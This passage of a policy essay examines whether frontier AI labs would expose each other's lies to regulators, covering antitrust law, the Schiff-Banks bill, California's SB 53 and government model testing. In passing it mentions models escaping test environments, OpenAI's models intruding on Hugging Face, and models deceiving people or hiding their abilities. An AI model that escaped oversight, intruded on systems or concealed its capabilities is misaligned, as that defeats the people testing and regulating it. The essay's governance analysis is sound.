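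A higher chance of exposure, p, lowers the threshold. Journalists, the FTC, outside evaluators and the labs' own employees are all looking for deception, so p may be high. If p is 0.9, the three-lab threshold falls from 33 to under 7. But at that level, officials would learn little from a rival's report that they would not have learned anyway.

The case for expecting labs to police each other can rest on s. A lab that would lose 67 because of a competitor's lie has good reason to pay for inspections that prevent it, as the nuclear utilities did after Three Mile Island. Three or four companies can also agree on terms more easily than thirty. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been discussing an industry standards body. Those talks began before September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario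 Amodei, publicly asked companies to coordinate on testing and auditing.

A large s also counts against policing, because once a competitor has lied, it gives other labs a reason to stay silent. Labs also lack the nuclear institute's advantages, since they compete for the same customers and some don't belong to the forum, including Musk's lab, now called SpaceXAI, and all startups.

Like the firms in the model, labs have a good reason to set up inspections together, but only a weak reason to report one another when there are no inspections.

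### Competition law and the proposed exemption

Antitrust law affects joint inspection much more than reporting a rival to the government, because labs that agree to inspect each other and punish a member that fails are competitors acting together. A lab that reports a rival acts alone, and American courts broadly protect companies that petition the government, even for selfish reasons.

Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that fear of antitrust law keeps labs from collaborating. In-house lawyers can't quickly tell researchers whether they may call a counterpart at another lab. In late 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and a formal opinion from either agency often takes months. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that members had been cautious even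 in discussing how to detect distillation, the practice of training a model on a competitor's outputs, and had not discussed how to counter it. The essay is not neutral, since it comes from people who advised the sponsors of a bill meant to solve the problem, and it concedes that rivalry between companies and their leaders may also limit cooperation.

The fear has some basis. Nine days after Amodei's September appeal, Scripps News reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) that an antitrust suit had accused the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, possibly at the expense of paying subscribers.

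Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced their bill in July with two members of the House. The announcement from Schiff's office, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), promoted it mainly as a defense against foreign distillation. The text, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), goes further and would let companies share information and assistance on six kinds of AI risk, including weapons, damage to critical infrastructure and models that escape human oversight. Companies could also agree to delay or limit a model if they first notified the Justice Department in writing. A company that relied on the exemption in court would have to prove that it acted in good faith and for no other substantial purpose.

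The bill would only partly help labs police each other's candor. One lab could ask another how its model escaped a test environment, and the two could compare records. The bill's list of risks would cover the escape but not a lie to a regulator about it. The protection for sharing information does not cover boycotts, so labs could not use it to shut out a dishonest competitor. The nuclear institute can threaten roughly that kind of exclusion when it suspends a utility. Antitrust officials could use a notice of a joint delay only to decide whether to seek an injunction, so the officials who test models would not learn of the delay unless a lab told them separately.

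The single-purpose requirement fits the exposing model badly. In that model, a rival speaks because it expects to win business, but the bill would protect only labs for which that motive was insubstantial.

AIP's tracker of science legislation lists no action on the bill since its introduction (*Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026*, 2026). *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports a separate attempt to put a narrow exemption into the annual defense policy law. Trump administration officials dismissed the labs' request for a broader exemption as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

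In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust specialists about joint agreements to slow AI down. According to its report *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most opposed an antitrust exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One recalled industries "setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another cited a Supreme Court ruling on professional engineers and doubted that agencies are allowed to weigh safety against lost competition at all. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that labs already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

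Just Security answers that guidance from federal agencies would not bind private plaintiffs or states, a fair point about a suit like the one in September. It cites the precedent of April 2014, when the agencies told companies that antitrust law should not stop them from sharing information about cyberattacks, but enough doubt remained that Congress wrote the protection into law 20 months later. Still, an exemption for sharing information would not make a lab readier to speak if it feared shared blame or had no access to a competitor's records.

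### What the labs have done so far

| Episode | What it concerned | Whether anyone went to a regulator |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025: OpenAI and Anthropic researchers criticize xAI | Openness about safety | No, they posted online |
| August 2025: OpenAI and Anthropic publish tests of each other's models | How safe the models were | No, they published the results |
| 2026: Google, OpenAI and Anthropic accuse Chinese labs of distillation | Rivalry and national security | They published, and the forum's director testified |
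| March 2026: Amodei calls OpenAI's account of its defense work lies | Mostly rivalry, partly safeguards | No, the charge was in a message to staff |
| April 2026: OpenAI asks states to investigate Musk | Rivalry | Yes, state attorneys general |
| September 2026: a European rival accuses OpenAI and Anthropic of lying about danger | Candor about danger | No, he told a reporter |

Only OpenAI asked officials to investigate a competitor. It wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware shortly before the trial of Musk's lawsuit against the company, complaining of anticompetitive conduct. The letter contained no information about whether xAI had been candid about its models.

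Amodei's charge against OpenAI came closer to one lab policing another's candor. Anthropic had refused to drop its limits on military uses of Claude, and OpenAI then reached its own agreement with the Defense Department. In a leaked message to Anthropic's staff, Amodei called OpenAI's public description of that work lies, though he soon apologized for the tone. Part of the quarrel was over whether OpenAI's safeguards meant anything. But the department had negotiated the agreement and knew its terms, so if OpenAI misled anyone, it was the public. Anthropic had also just lost business in the dispute, so Amodei was not a disinterested witness.

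The complaints about distillation look most like Mylan's, because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed conduct that was taking something from them. If an American competitor understated an incident to officials, it would not hurt them until somebody found out.

This record is weak evidence that labs lack a motive to report each other. Nobody has established that any lab deceived a regulator, so there may have been nothing to report. A lab could also have tipped off an official or a journalist in private, in which case the public would credit someone else with the disclosure.

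### Who checks instead

The most direct accusation that a lab broke a candor rule came from a nonprofit watchdog, the Midas Project. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires major AI companies to publish and follow a plan for preventing catastrophes, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The law also forbids misleading statements about compliance. In its first test, described in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the Midas Project alleged in February that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that its own plan required.

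OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk. At that level, its plan called for extra protections in case a model deceived people or hid its abilities. OpenAI replied that those protections applied only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not. It conceded that the plan's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test of whether a model could work that way. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI should then have clarified the plan before releasing the model. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public outcome seems to have followed.

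The Midas Project based its complaint entirely on documents that OpenAI had published. Anthropic or Google could have made the same complaint with more expertise, but each has its own plan, whose wording a competitor could criticize. A nonprofit has almost no share of the industry's trust to lose.

Employees have information that rivals and watchdogs lack. Dyck and colleagues found that employees expose far more corporate fraud than competitors do. SB 53 protects some lab employees who report serious dangers, but it does not give them a share of the fines, as the Ranbaxy whistleblower received under the False Claims Act. Many lab employees also own shares that could lose value if they exposed their employer.

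Outside evaluators may get a stronger role. Anthropic has been promoting a draft federal bill, summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), under which evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine labs periodically. An evaluator who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours. Labs could pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. The reporting duty resembles the nuclear institute's and goes beyond the auditors' role under the accord. But it covers only imminent catastrophic risks, so a misleading account of a smaller incident would not trigger it.

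Government testers learn the most about labs' models, but their work is the least visible to the public. An executive order asks labs to give the government 30 days with a new frontier model before release. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows their release. The administration has rejected or pulled back several models. It also put export controls on two of Anthropic's models for 18 days, according to Just Security. Labs don't formally need a permit, but officials can evidently act against one lab's model and leave the others alone. Because they do so in secret, rivals can't tell whether candid labs fare better.

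### The joint statement on cryptography

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both had a chance to be candid about the same problem. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet. Both companies told the government. On December 2 the NSA urged everyone to move faster to newer encryption, and on December 5 the labs issued a joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026), confirming the findings and saying they posed no immediate threat to the public.

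Each lab volunteered information about what its own models could do. Doing so put the labs' research at risk, because the administration responded by asking them to pause that line of work, according to VandeHei, who could not establish whether all of them did. But each lab knew that competitors had similar models. If one had kept quiet, officials would have known from another's report exactly what to ask it. Labs that work on the same problems therefore give a regulator the kind of check that caught Cruise, without accusing anyone.

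The labs said they reported the weaknesses "promptly", but they withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Withholding the methods keeps attackers from copying them. But without the dates, the public has to trust that the reports were prompt, as it had to trust Anthropic's account of the false visa applications. The government may know more, since VandeHei dates the private conversations to the summer.

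Officials rewarded this disclosure more than the one in October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, praised the companies' cooperation, and the White House circulated their statement. But officials had reasons to be pleased that had little to do with candor. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings in which bitcoin plunged and even security experts struggled to judge the threat. The government wanted calm, and the labs had consulted it on what to disclose and when. A lab that contradicted the official account might have been received less warmly, however candid it was.

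### Whether the warnings serve the leaders

If OpenAI and Anthropic exaggerated the danger of their models, they would be deceiving regulators, just as they would by hiding an incident. Uljan Sharka accuses them of this. He runs Domyn, an Italian company that the European Union chose to build an open-source frontier model. In *Europe's $2B AI upstart says OpenAI, Anthropic are lying about safety*, VandeHei (2026) quotes him calling the labs' warnings "a big lie". Sharka argues that the technology has reached a plateau, that labs train models to act frighteningly, and that the alarm props up their valuations and gives them time.

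Domyn sells a product that competes with those of OpenAI and Anthropic. The model predicts that this kind of rival will speak out, because it has business to win and would share little of the leaders' blame. But Sharka offered only his experience of building AI systems, with no evidence from inside either lab. OpenAI and Anthropic reply that their fears come from testing models he has never seen. That may be true, but outsiders would have to take the labs' word on the point in dispute.

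Evidence from outsiders is more useful. Hugging Face itself detected the July intrusion by OpenAI's models, and the State Department counted the visa applications. The NSA, which employs its own code-breakers, thought the encryption findings serious enough to issue a public warning less than ten weeks after Sharka spoke of a plateau. The dangers that outsiders have been able to check were real, but forecasts of much worse ones are harder for anyone to verify.

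A milder charge is that the dangers are real but the leading labs want rules that suit them. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, lists Aidan Gomez, who heads the smaller AI company Cohere, among critics who expect such rules to entrench the largest labs. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Anthropic's draft bill gives these critics some support. It would override some state laws and let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.

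Anthropic replied that the draft contains sensible proposals it has advocated openly since June. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits on themselves on the same day. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the positions of five companies and finds a variety of proposals without clear rules. Companies risk little by requesting strict limits that nobody has defined.

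A company can profit from a rule and still be right that people need it. The charge of self-interest is a good reason to read the leading labs' drafts closely, but it is a poor guide to whether they have been candid, as it was with Holmes and the makers of test kits. It also weakens any accusation one lab might make against another, because officials who think the leaders are trying to keep out competitors will suspect the accuser's motives.

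### What would settle it

The labs' internal messages would be the best evidence, and the FTC's inquiry may uncover some. If they showed that one lab knew of a competitor's hidden incident and decided to keep quiet, its stated reasons would show which term in the model mattered. If the labs turned out to know almost nothing about each other's incidents, better access to that information would do more than a stronger motive to police each other.

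An antitrust exemption would test whether lawyers' caution about competition law is the main obstacle to labs exchanging records of incidents. If it is, labs should start exchanging them within months of the new law, including labs outside the forum. If they keep investigating separately, competition law was probably a minor obstacle.

The labs could also repeat the 2025 tests in a way that measures candor. Each lab would first give a government tester the safety results it had reported for a model. A competitor would then run the same tests several times on the same version to see how much the scores vary by chance. If its scores differed from the reported ones by much more than that variation, the labs would need to explain the gap to the government tester.

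Nobody yet knows how officials would treat the first lab to inform on another. They could announce in advance that a lab won't face extra checks for reporting a competitor's deception. In the model, this makes reporting worthwhile even if it brings some retaliation. If labs then began reporting incidents that were already months old, that would show they had been withholding what they knew about each other.
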